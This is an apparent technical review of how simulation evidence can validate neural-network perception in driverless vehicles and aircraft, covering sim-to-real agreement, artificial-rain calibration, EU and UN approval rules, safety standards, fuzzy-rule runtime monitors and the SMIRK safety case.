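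The system was right on both images or wrong on both for 89% of the features compared. The results differed only about 2% of the time for the driver's expression, the driver's gender and the presence of a phone. The system did worse with luggage partly hidden behind the front seats and with a dark belt on a black shirt. Some disagreement may come from randomness in the system, which gave consistent answers to repeated inputs only a little over 90% of the time. Sorokin and Friedl reduced this effect by running each image three times and taking the majority answer.

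The 89% does not show how often simulated failures recur. Two invented sets of 100 answers have the same agreement:

| | Right on both | Wrong on both | Wrong only in simulation | Wrong only in reality | Simulated failures that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 89 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Set B | 69 | 20 | 5 | 6 | 20 of 25 |

The simulator doesn't help predict failures in set A, but four fifths of the failures it predicts in set B are real. Sorokin and Friedl plot all four outcomes for each scene and feature, so their data could be used to calculate two more useful figures, the share of simulated failures that recur with real sensors and the share of real failures that the simulator misses.

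Agreement on whole scenes is also lower than agreement on single features. The comparison covers 12 features, and in the main tests one wrong answer fails a scene. If disagreements were independent, all 12 features would agree in only 25% of scenes (0.89¹²). The true share is probably higher because disagreements are concentrated in a few features.

Still, of the methods here, rebuilding scenes comes closest to what a driver-monitoring rule needs. Engineers who rebuild a scene can match the pose and the lamp directly, whereas Fahmy and colleagues' real and simulated test images had different mixtures of poses. The engineers could test each cell of the invented driver-camera table with real people and compare the real and simulated failure rates.

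### When the same setting means different weather

Weather is harder to match. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine artificial rain on test sites, where nozzles spray water in front of real sensors. Engineers usually describe such a test by its nominal intensity, the rainfall the equipment is set to produce, but the actual rainfall can differ a lot.

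Xia and colleagues cite rain measurements from two European test sites. At one, settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced measured rates of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. At the other, a setting of 17 produced 19, and a setting of 101 produced 83. A system that passed every test at the first site up to the 50 setting would have been tested only in rain of up to about 31 millimetres per hour. If its manufacturer then approved it for 50, the safety argument would cover heavier rain than the system had been tested in.

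The rain's intensity also varies within a site. Xia and colleagues measured the rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. Two of the paths through this area corresponded to 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres per hour of real rain.

Even at the correct intensity, artificial rain can have drops of the wrong size or speed, which changes how it scatters light. In an earlier lidar test that Xia and colleagues describe, the number of points returned from a target fell as the rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at 120 millimetres per hour. The researchers who ran that test attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops. Rules learned from these results could predict that lidar performs better in very heavy rain than in moderately heavy rain.

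Xia and colleagues therefore compare the drops' sizes and speeds with about 10,000 samples of real rain. They also check whether lidar responds as it does in 728 recordings from real rain. Engineers would need to relate computer-generated weather to real weather in a similar way. For example, a car cannot use a rule about "half-strength" fog, the kind of setting that Li and colleagues varied, until someone converts that setting to metres of visibility.

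### Scores for how realistic a simulator is

Researchers often judge a simulator by its images without running the network under test. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two matching images by brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 if they are identical. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images by features from a neural network, so it doesn't need matching pairs. A lower FID means the collections are more alike.

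*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* reports an SSIM of 0.21 between simulated and real camera images. Mixed reality, which combines virtual content with a real vehicle and its sensors, raised this to 0.93 and cut the lidar error by more than 60%. Part of that improvement is expected if most of the image is real. Mixed reality also limits rule learning, because engineers can freely set only the virtual part of the scene.

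Image scores are quick to calculate, but they are poor evidence about the sim-to-real gap for a particular network. When Sorokin and Friedl processed their rendered cabins to look more like real photographs, the FID fell only from 159.5 to 151.9, which they still consider a large distance, but agreement between simulated and real answers rose by 2.6%. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images do not always change a vehicle's behaviour, and that a small timing error can change the result of a test that nearly failed. They found only three studies that each measured all of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, and these do not necessarily trace how one affects the next.

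An average score for the network under test can hide the sim-to-real gap in particular conditions. If a simulator makes dark scenes too easy and bright scenes too hard, the two errors may cancel in the average, even though the simulated failures occur under the wrong lighting conditions.

### Realistic images and named parameters

Newer simulators get their realism from recordings or image generators. *Gaussian splatting*, for example, rebuilds a filmed scene from many soft coloured blobs, which a computer can draw from other viewpoints. *Cam2Sim* (2026) presents a tool that turns real recordings into CARLA scenarios and renders them this way. In one urban scenario, a camera-based driving model behaved more like it had on the real road when given these images than when given CARLA's standard ones.

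This kind of realism limits which parameters engineers can vary. They can still move the camera and change the car's path, but the light and weather largely come from the recording. To learn a rule about the height of the sun, they would need recordings from many times of day or another model that changes the lighting. If that model renders shadows incorrectly, it reintroduces the difference between simulated and real images that the recording was meant to remove.

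*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a driving network trained only on real data to check neurally rendered views. The network's perception score changed little between two sets of rendered views, while its planning score fell more. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar situations rather than to image errors. The small change in perception score is encouraging for average perception, but it doesn't show that the network fails under the same conditions on rendered images as on real ones.

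Other methods keep an ordinary simulator and make its output look real. *NeuralSRender* (2026) uses CARLA's scene data to guide a video generator. A detector trained on the generated videos scored 40.6 on real photographs, compared with 35.1 for one trained on CARLA's own images. When the generator received only depth information, the score was 30.9, worse than with no generator. The result shows that such videos can be better training material, but testing whether simulated failures recur would require running one fixed detector on matching real and generated scenes.

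*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) provides matching scenes by rebuilding real drives in a simulator and then translating the images back into a realistic style. After translation, one 3D detector reached a mean average precision of nearly 70% against the original scenes. The remaining disagreement comes from both slightly misplaced cars in the rebuilt scene and differences in appearance. Testing a rule about distance requires separating these two sources of error, because a misplaced car makes the distance wrong, while an unrealistic-looking car can give the wrong failure rate even when the distance is right.

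After translation, the simulator's named parameters still describe the image only if the generator preserves the scene. Sorokin and Friedl tried several image generators on their cabin scenes and found that the driver's arms could move or the camera could shift from the front to the side, so that the recorded settings no longer matched the image. Simpler style processing fitted their method better, although it made the images only slightly more realistic.

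Even occasional mistakes of this kind can distort the failure rate outside a rule. Take the two high-lamp cells of the invented driver-camera table, where the network fails on 3% of images outside the rule and 80% inside it. Suppose a generator turns the head too far in 5% of the images meant for the cell outside the rule. The measured failure rate there becomes

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 80% ≈ 6.9%,

which is more than double the true rate. The opposite mistake would lower the rate inside the rule only from 80% to about 76%. The rule would still look accurate while the claim about the conditions outside it became unreliable.

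*BodyBridge* (2026) measures this problem for pedestrians by checking whether their joints stay where the simulator put them. The untranslated images have exact poses but look very different from the real KITTI images. Engineers could use such a check to discard generated images that no longer match their settings. But a program that locates joints is itself a perception system, and it may do badly in the same darkness or clutter as the network under test. Discarding every image where the program's joint positions differ from the simulator's could therefore remove many of the failures the test was supposed to find.

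## What vehicle and aircraft authorities ask of simulation evidence

Authorities accept simulation as evidence for driverless vehicles, but only from simulators that the manufacturer has compared with physical tests. European law sets out a procedure for this, called a credibility assessment. The procedure doesn't mention surrogates fitted to simulator results, so an assessor would have to work out from general definitions whether a failure-region rule needs its own validation. Aviation guidance on neural networks is less settled, but aviation has long had rules for checking the tools that engineers rely on.

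The documents differ in legal force. Some are laws, which manufacturers must obey. An accepted means of compliance is a method an authority has agreed in advance will satisfy the law, though an applicant may propose another. A voluntary standard has no legal force unless a law or contract refers to it.

| Text | Subject | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval of driverless vehicles | Binding and in force, amended in March 2026 |
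| UN Regulation 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | Adopted in June 2026 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | The same subject, under a different treaty | Adopted in June 2026; each country decides how to bring it into its own law |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault | Voluntary, published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary, published in 2024 |
| DO-178C and DO-330 | Aircraft software and the tools used to make and test it | Accepted means of compliance |
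| EASA's work on AI | Machine learning in aviation | Guidance from 2021 and 2024; formal proposal in November 2025 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft systems | Still in draft in 2025 |

### What European law allows

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route or in a car park. It doesn't cover cameras that monitor the driver, like the ones Fahmy and colleagues tested, because a fully automated vehicle has no driver. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance has its own annex on the credibility of virtual testing.

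Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or a road. They must show what the simulator is for, that it is valid for the scenario, and how well its results correlate with physical tests. Simulated runs cannot replace the minimum set of physical tests that the approval authority must conduct or witness.

That minimum set lists only 14 situations for collision avoidance, such as a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h. Passing each one once would show with 95% confidence that a vehicle's failure rate is below about 19%, assuming the 14 runs are a random sample of real driving. The authority can add scenarios and choose the test parameters, so it could use a manufacturer's failure rules to pick difficult tests.

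Most combinations of conditions will never be physically tested, but the manufacturer must still show the authority that the system controls the vehicle safely under them. This is the claim about conditions outside the rule, and simulation will often supply much of the evidence for it.

The regulation's definition of operational safety covers missed and false detections even when nothing is broken, as well as disturbances such as fog, shadows and sunlight. The manufacturer has to compare the system with a human driver in comparable service, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A low average failure rate is therefore not enough if there is a failure region in which the system is much worse than a person.

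The operational design domain has to include conditions that the vehicle can recognise, covering rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog, road markings, the type of road and, where relevant, the geographical area. A failure rule about fog or darkness could therefore become a limit on the domain, but a rule about the model of another car could not.

The vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop at the edge of its domain, which makes some accurate rules impractical as limits on the domain. If a network fails when the sun is low and straight ahead, a shuttle whose domain excluded those conditions might have to stop every time it turned west in the evening. The regulation also allows temporary restrictions within the domain, such as a lower maximum speed, which could be a more practical way to apply such a rule. The manufacturer would then have to show that the vehicle is safe at the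 lower speed.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking and left the credibility assessment unchanged. The manufacturer of a parking system must now specify the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. Testers place an object of that size on the vehicle's path, including behind curves and on ramps. A failure rule with a size threshold could suggest this minimum size, and the tests would check it with real sensors.

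### A credibility assessment, step by step

Suppose a driverless shuttle uses a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images. In simulation, the network often misses pedestrians more than 30 metres away when the sun is low and straight ahead. The manufacturer wants to use the same simulator to show that misses are rare in ordinary daylight.

The manufacturer starts by describing the simulator and its limits. The European Commission's regulation requires a clear test objective, the range of parameters that the simulator can assess, the modelling assumptions and the sources of uncertainty. It sets no figure for how much the simulated and real results may differ, so the manufacturer has to justify the difference it allows. For example, the manufacturer might declare that the simulator doesn't model dirt on the lens, and that the simulated miss rate may differ from the real one by up to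 one percentage point.

The manufacturer then decides how much scrutiny each model or tool needs, based on how badly people could be hurt if it is wrong and how much its results influence the driving system. Some need a full assessment, some need one only if the assessor wants it, and some need none. The shuttle's model of camera glare would clearly need a full assessment.

The manufacturer keeps records that link every result to a version of the simulator and its settings. It also documents the data behind the simulator and the training of its users. A simulation with random elements must be able to repeat a run exactly. The Grand Theft Auto V setup in the car-detector study would have trouble meeting this requirement because it doesn't control the pedestrians.

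Verification checks that the software implements its models correctly. Engineers look for coding errors, estimate numerical errors such as rounding, and try enough combinations of inputs to find unrealistic behaviour. Rules that describe spurious failures, like those Jodat and colleagues learned for an autopilot, could help engineers find such behaviour.

A sensitivity analysis then identifies the parameters that affect the results most, so that engineers can calibrate them carefully. For the shuttle, these might include the camera's exposure time and the strength of reflections inside the lens. A failure rule based on the sun's height and the pedestrian's distance would include neither parameter, but both could shift the rule's boundary.

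Validation compares the simulator with the real world. The regulation suggests detection rate as one measure, and it suits a perception system well. Suppose engineers stage 400 separate encounters with pedestrian dummies in ordinary daylight and recreate them in the simulator. The miss rate over many simulated runs is 1%, while the real camera misses 8 of the 400 dummies, or 2%.

The simulated miss rate of 1% and the real rate of 2% differ by one percentage point, which just meets the tolerance. But with 8 misses in 400 real encounters, the 95% upper limit on the real miss rate is about 3.6%, so the true difference could be 2.6 points. The regulation doesn't specify a number of tests or a confidence level for this comparison. An assessor who looked only at the two percentages would accept a simulator that may be well outside the tolerance.

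The manufacturer can also choose which parts of the simulation to validate, either individual models of the sensors, vehicle and environment or combinations of them. It could therefore compare rendered images with real ones without running the perception network on either. An assessor should also ask for the network's detection results on matching real and simulated scenes.

Finally, the manufacturer calculates the uncertainty in the simulated results. It separates variation that it can't reduce, such as differences in pedestrians' clothing, from gaps in its knowledge that more testing could fill. It works out how both affect the results and adds a safety margin where needed. For the shuttle, a cautious claim would be a miss rate of at most 3.6%, instead of 1%, in the tested daylight conditions.

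All this goes into a simulation handbook, which the authority reviews. The authority may also run its own physical tests. The outcome is an "envelope", the range of uses for which the simulator can support approval.

In this example the envelope is ordinary daylight. The rule about low sun falls outside it, even though it came from the same simulator, because the engineers staged no encounters in low sun. The manufacturer could still decide not to run the shuttle in low sun, but it couldn't rely on the rule to set how low the sun may be before the shuttle has to stop.

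The manufacturer must choose enough validation scenarios that the simulator will perform the same way in scenarios outside them. This requirement looks very hard to meet for neural networks. Li and colleagues' weather boundaries transferred poorly even between images from one drive. That result concerned a surrogate and artificial weather, but it shows how much a network's behaviour can change between similar scenes.

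### Where a surrogate would fit

The regulation defines a model as "a description or representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, or process", which clearly covers a surrogate. A surrogate is less clearly a "simulation model", which has inputs that vary over time, because a surrogate usually takes one fixed set of parameter values. Virtual testing means testing with simulation models, so a manufacturer shouldn't assume that a surrogate's predictions count as test results.

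The rules on scrutiny suggest matching a surrogate's validation to its use. If engineers use it only to choose which scenes to simulate, every reported result still comes from the simulator, so the surrogate needs little validation. If its predictions replace simulator runs, as in the runway study, its errors directly change the safety figure, so it should get a full assessment.

That assessment would need two comparisons, because the tolerance between simulation and reality limits only the sim-to-real gap, e_real − e_sim. The assessment has no separate step for the gap between the surrogate and the simulator. That gap could be treated as uncertainty in the modelling structure, for which the European Commission suggests comparing the outputs of different modelling approaches. New simulator runs, chosen independently of those used to fit the surrogate, would provide that comparison.

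A rule that runs in the vehicle and triggers a stop is part of the driving system. The authority has to check how the vehicle behaves at the edge of its operational design domain, so it would test such a rule along with the rest of the system.

Service experience can then expose a misplaced boundary. Manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay and show every year that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed. These reports cover safety-relevant events, but not every missed detection or the conditions in which the network succeeded, so they can't supply e_real or the operational distribution. The manufacturer would have to record that data separately.

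### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted a regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation 185, which covers vehicles from light quadricycles to buses and heavy trucks. The regulation falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's approvals. In the same week, WP.29 adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 for members of a 1998 treaty, including the United States.

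The UN regulation and the global technical regulation on automated driving systems are both built around a safety case, the assurance case for the whole driving system. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN regulation, and a designated assessor reviews it under the global one. Validation should combine simulation, track tests and road tests. Regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover the conditions it could reasonably foresee. UN News (2026) reports that simulation tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

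Neither text relies mainly on fixed performance limits. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes the draft global rule as a "safety assurance" approach that puts significant weight on credible testing. In March, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

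This approach can accommodate failure rules, since an assessor can read one as a description of a dangerous scenario. It also makes it more important that the assessor asks good questions, because without a fixed limit, a weak argument about the conditions outside a rule could pass if nobody challenges it.

The UN regulation may give simulation a larger role than EU law does. In April the Commission explained the draft's provisions on confirmatory tests, which an assessor uses to check the manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor may run these tests virtually, within the simulator's scope and capability. GlobalAutoRegs also records a June proposal to amend the global rule, which would have required manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limitations.

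Much of the detail is unfinished. A guidance document is meant to explain simulation credibility, the operational design domain and the structure of a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists a refined version as due in September. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for the working group's October meeting still included requests to change the guidance. At that meeting, Britain pointed out requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and the Commission presented further work on testing and generating evidence.

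Japan also asked for work on end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. If such a system has no separate list of detected objects, engineers can't score its perception directly and would have to learn failure rules from the vehicle's behaviour. Those rules might be closer to what authorities care about, but engineers would learn less from them about the cause of a failure.

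The UN group has not yet decided how to regulate the data and training behind AI. The Netherlands proposed a management system that would cover data, model development and testing through company processes, without special AI tests for each product. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a reference document on AI in vehicles is due to reach WP.29 in June 2027. The EU credibility assessment covers simulation used to validate a driving system but sets no rules for using synthetic images to train the network.

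Industry and outside groups read the new rules differently. The carmakers' association OICA welcomed them as a basis for certification. Elliot London of rFpro, which sells simulators, goes further in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, arguing that the draft global rule turns simulation from a "nice to have" into a legal duty. However, a global technical regulation creates no such duty in a country until that country brings it into its own law. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules the beginning of a framework that will need refinement, not a definitive validation of the technology.

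### The approach in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority reviews a credibility assessment before a car goes on sale. The road safety regulator NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global rule in January 2026. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the treaty is expected to start bringing some or all of an adopted rule into national law. A member that can't do so must tell WP.29 why.

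AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run vehicle registration and licensing, supported the draft's preference for performance requirements over prescriptive ones. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the update may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and comments are open until July 2027. For now, a US manufacturer could include failure rules in a safety case, but there is no binding federal procedure for showing that the rules are credible.

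### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur even though every component works as designed. In the standard, a triggering condition is a condition that sets off such a hazard, such as low sun that blinds a camera so that the car fails to brake.

A failure-region rule is a good candidate for a triggering condition, which is why Fahmy and colleagues developed theirs. It qualifies only if the perception error contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. As in the taxiing studies, that depends on the controller and on how long the error lasts, so a rule learned from single images is not enough to establish this.

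ISO 21448 also separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Learning a rule moves a scenario from unknown to known, so engineers can fix the system or restrict its operation. They still need separate evidence that the remaining unknown scenarios pose an acceptably low risk.

The older standard ISO 26262 concerns hazards caused by malfunctions. It rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the situation and whether a driver could control the vehicle. These ratings determine how much safety effort is required. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the same ratings to weaknesses of perception networks, such as failing to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions. A failure rule could make the exposure rating more specific if records of real driving show how often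 the rule's conditions occur.

Pavlitska and colleagues find that, of the standards they compare, ISO/PAS 8800 has the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning, including on robustness and on how well a network performs on new data. It recommends measures such as robustness tests, redundant components and data augmentation, which adds altered or artificial examples to the training set. Images generated from a failure rule could be used as such examples. The American standard UL 4600 also addresses neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that none of these documents fully covers the limitations of neural networks.

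The voluntary standards still affect legal approval. EU law requires the people who assess a driverless system to be competent in ISO 26262 and in the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448. A manufacturer that presents its failure rules as triggering conditions is therefore using a term its assessors know.

### Aircraft

The main aircraft software standard, DO-178C, relies on tracing code back to written requirements. The individual weights in a neural network can't be traced this way because nobody writes requirements for them, and He and Schumann note that the standard covers only traditional flight software. EASA and the FAA accept DO-178C as a means of compliance, but following it isn't enough to justify certifying a runway detector that uses a neural network.

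EASA's 2021 guidance covers systems in which AI assists a person, and the 2024 edition added systems in which people and AI work as a team. Applicants must describe the machine-learning component's operational design domain using parameters and show that their data represent it. Rendered images would presumably have to meet the same data objectives as real ones, in addition to any checks on the simulator. The 2021 guidance includes a worked example, a neural network for visual landing guidance, that is close to the runway detector.

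This guidance isn't binding. In November 2025 EASA took a more formal step by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance.

SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to give developers of machine-learning systems an agreed process. Applicants can't count on it as a means of compliance until an authority recognises it. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours introducing AI gradually and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in service. It contains no general method for approving a neural network, so applicants have to agree on an approach with the FAA for each project, as Xwing was doing for its cargo aircraft.

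The rules on tools are much clearer. A developer has to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. DO-330 describes how to qualify tools at five levels of rigour. The strictest levels are for tools that could put an error into critical aircraft software, and the lightest is for tools that could only fail to detect one.

DO-330 dates from 2011 and was not written for learned surrogates, but its logic is easy to apply to them. A simulator that automates a required test could at worst fail to detect an error, so it would normally need only the lightest qualification level. If a surrogate's predictions are also used to justify skipping other checks, the surrogate would need a stricter level when the software is critical. A program that converts learned rules into code for an onboard monitor could introduce an error into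 the aircraft's software, so it might need one of the strictest levels.

Developers can avoid some tool qualification by verifying the tool's output. If they test a finished rule on fresh simulator runs and review the monitor's code by hand, they may not need to qualify the program that learned the rule. Qualification shows only that a tool meets its specification. X-Plane could draw every shadow as specified, and its images could still differ from what a wing camera records on a real runway.

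Another standard, ASTM F3269, reduces how much must be proved about a network. As He and Schumann describe, it treats the network's output as untrusted and lets a separately certified monitor, written as conventional software, switch to a trusted fallback. The safety argument then depends heavily on the monitor recognising when to switch.

The table compares the main requirements with what a failure-region rule can contribute.

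| Requirement | What a rule could supply | What it could not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits that the vehicle can recognise (EU) | A proposed limit, if the vehicle can measure the condition | Evidence that the limit is right for the real sensor |
| Simulation validated against physical tests (EU and UN) | Conditions worth testing first | The physical results |
| Safe control in untested conditions (EU) | A region to avoid or treat with caution | A real failure rate for everything outside it |
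| A safety case covering foreseeable scenarios (UN) | Readable descriptions of dangerous scenarios | Evidence that the list is complete |
| Triggering conditions (ISO 21448) | Candidates for analysis | The link from a perception error to a hazard |
| Data that represent the operational domain (EASA) | Conditions that may need more images | Evidence that the images represent real flights |
| Tool qualification (DO-330) | An output that engineers can verify | Evidence that the simulator matches the world |

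## Using condition rules in an assurance case for a monitored perception component

If a vehicle checks a failure rule while driving and stops using the network's output when the rule applies, the rule becomes a runtime monitor. A runtime monitor checks a component in service and triggers a safer response when it detects signs of a problem. The safety argument must then also account for the monitor's errors.

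In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Weiss and Trapp learned readable rules for an object detector, used them as a monitor and built an assurance case on the results. They worked with real photographs, so their argument doesn't need to show that rules learned from simulated images also hold for real ones.

### Fuzzy rules from real photographs

A rule such as "head turned more than 60 degrees" either applies or doesn't. A fuzzy rule applies to a degree between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the current conditions resemble a typical example, called the prototype. Salvi and colleagues calculate the degree as

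μ(o) = 1 / (1 + |o − p|² / σ²),

where o is the list of current conditions, p is the prototype and σ measures how widely the rule's examples are spread.

Take an invented monitor with two rules about image brightness. The "dark" rule has its prototype at 18, a spread of 20 and a predicted error score of 0.8. The "bright" rule has its prototype at 110, a spread of 40 and a score of 0.2. An image with a brightness of 40 matches "dark" to a degree of 0.45 and "bright" to a degree of 0.25. The weighted average of the two scores is

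(0.45 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) / (0.45 + 0.25) ≈ 0.59.

The average is above 0.5, so the monitor rejects the image. At a brightness of 50, the average falls to 0.49, so the monitor accepts the image.

Salvi and colleagues used the YOLOv5x6 detector and 8,753 images from BDD100k, 6,127 for learning and 2,626 for validation. Each image came with human labels for weather, road type and time of day. They added values for five properties calculated from the image, which were brightness, contrast, clearness, whether it was blurred, and whether it had low contrast.

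The method found ten rules. Eight describe conditions in which the detector is reliable, including a snowy city street in the daytime. The other two describe conditions in which it is unreliable, which are a city street on a clear night and a city street on an overcast day.

The researchers then wrote an operational design domain that excludes the two unreliable conditions. For the night-time condition, it excludes the combination of a brightness of 18.167, a contrast of 2.18 and a clearness of 0.12. These are the prototype's exact values, and hardly any image will match all three. μ doesn't give a boundary either, because it never reaches zero. To exclude a region, engineers would have to choose a cut-off, such as μ above 0.5, and measure the failure rate outside that region.

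### Errors caught and images rejected

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures for comparing monitors. In this study, safety gain is the share of images on which the detector errs and the monitor raises an alert. Residual hazard is the share on which the detector errs and the monitor raises no alert. Availability cost is the share on which the monitor raises an alert although the detector made no relevant error.

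Salvi and colleagues compared their monitor with three standard classifiers and a random one. The table shows safety gain converted to the share of errors caught. An error is hazardous here if the detector misses a car in the region directly ahead.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Availability cost | Hazardous errors caught | Availability cost for hazardous errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 23.6% | 40% | 43.1% |
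| Gaussian naive Bayes | 39% | 20.8% | 38% | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 20.6% | 23% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 7% | 5.0% | 85% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 1.4% | 0% | 3.2% |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can improve safety without reducing availability, but the figures support only the claim about availability. The fuzzy monitor rarely flags the detector's output, and it caught a smaller share of errors than any other monitor, including the random one. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the gain is low because the detector is already reliable inside the chosen domain, but it still made an error on more than 40% of the validation images, which left plenty to catch.

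The result for hazardous errors is weak evidence either way. The published rates correspond to about 13 hazardous errors, and a monitor that rejected 3.2% of images at random would miss all 13 about two thirds of the time. The other monitors are weak baselines. Naive Bayes caught 38% of hazardous errors but rejected 39% of images, which is no better than chance. The neural network rejected about 8% of images in one test and 77% in the other, so the two results probably come from different versions of the network.

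### From missed cars to a crash rate

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) provides the template for the assurance case. Its top claim is that the rate of crashes caused by perception errors stays below a set limit, assuming that every other component works as designed. Engineers list the driving situations in which a sequence of perception errors can cause a crash. For each situation, they multiply how often it occurs by how often the errors occur and how often those errors cause a crash. They weight the error rate for each condition by how often that condition occurs in operation. Combining the numbers is arithmetic, so an assessor can concentrate on the evidence for each number and on whether the list of situations is complete.

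Salvi and colleagues applied the template to one situation, a stopped car ahead. They assumed that one appears every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and ten images per second, the vehicle moves 1.1 metres between images, which gives a frequency of 0.0022 per image. They put the error rate in the eight reliable conditions at 0.232 and assumed that every error causes a crash. The result is

0.232 × 0.0022 × 1 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per image.

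At ten images per second, that is 18 crashes an hour. Nobody would accept such a limit, but it greatly overstates the danger because the vehicle's tracker remembers a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and a crash takes another five misses. The chance of 14 misses in a row is about one in a billion if misses are independent, but 23% if a detector that misses a car once keeps missing it. Still images can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

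Of the three numbers, only the error rate comes from data, and its meaning is unclear. The formula in the assurance case uses the number of hazardous errors per image, but only about 0.5% of the validation images contained one, far fewer than 23%. Salvi and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also leave the acceptable crash rate to a safety expert, so the case shows how to calculate a limit but doesn't show that the vehicle meets one.

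### SMIRK, a safety case confined to a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system developed entirely with simulated data. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the "safety cage", rejects objects that don't resemble the training images. If YOLOv5 detects a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the detection, the car brakes.

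The top claim is that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements within a very small operational design domain. The domain covers rural roads in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Both the tests and the intended operation take place in the simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK must never be used in a real vehicle.

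One subclaim is that the test platform represents the operational platform. This is easy to support for SMIRK, because both are the same simulator. For a real car, the subclaim would have to cover the whole sim-to-real gap. Borg and colleagues also point out limits of the simulation that would matter for a real car. The simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, so the only objects that should not trigger braking are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. All pedestrians share one radar signature.

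The independent test used 208,884 images showing a woman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. Within 80 metres, the safety cage reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. SMIRK still met its requirement of missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

That average does not show how unevenly the safety cage's errors were distributed across pedestrians. The cage reduces unnecessary braking, but over all distances in this test it also caused 2,762 additional misses, of which 2,546 were images of the construction worker. Once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

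In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 planned scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting the pedestrian. That scenario still counts as a pass because the requirement is only that SMIRK starts to brake. The safety case therefore supports a claim about recognising pedestrians and starting to brake, which is weaker than a claim about avoiding harm.

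### The argument for a rule learned in simulation

Salvi and colleagues avoided the sim-to-real gap by using real images, and Borg and colleagues by staying in the simulator. A manufacturer that learns a rule in simulation and uses it on the road has to deal with that gap. For example, the network in the driverless shuttle from the credibility assessment often misses distant pedestrians in simulation when the sun is low and straight ahead. The manufacturer wants the shuttle to operate in ordinary daylight and stop when the rule applies.

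| Claim | Evidence needed | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule fits the simulator | Fresh simulator runs outside the rule, drawn after engineers have fixed it | A cluster of failures outside the rule |
| The simulator fits the world for this network | The network's results on matched real and simulated scenes, on both sides of the rule's boundary | Real misses in scenes that pass in simulation |
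| The shuttle can measure the condition | Road trials that compare the monitor with an independent reference | The monitor relies on the same image or network that is failing |
| Engineers know how often the condition occurs | A full year of records from the shuttle's routes | A new route or timetable |
| The shuttle responds safely | Complete runs in which the condition begins at the worst moment | The response comes too late or creates another hazard |

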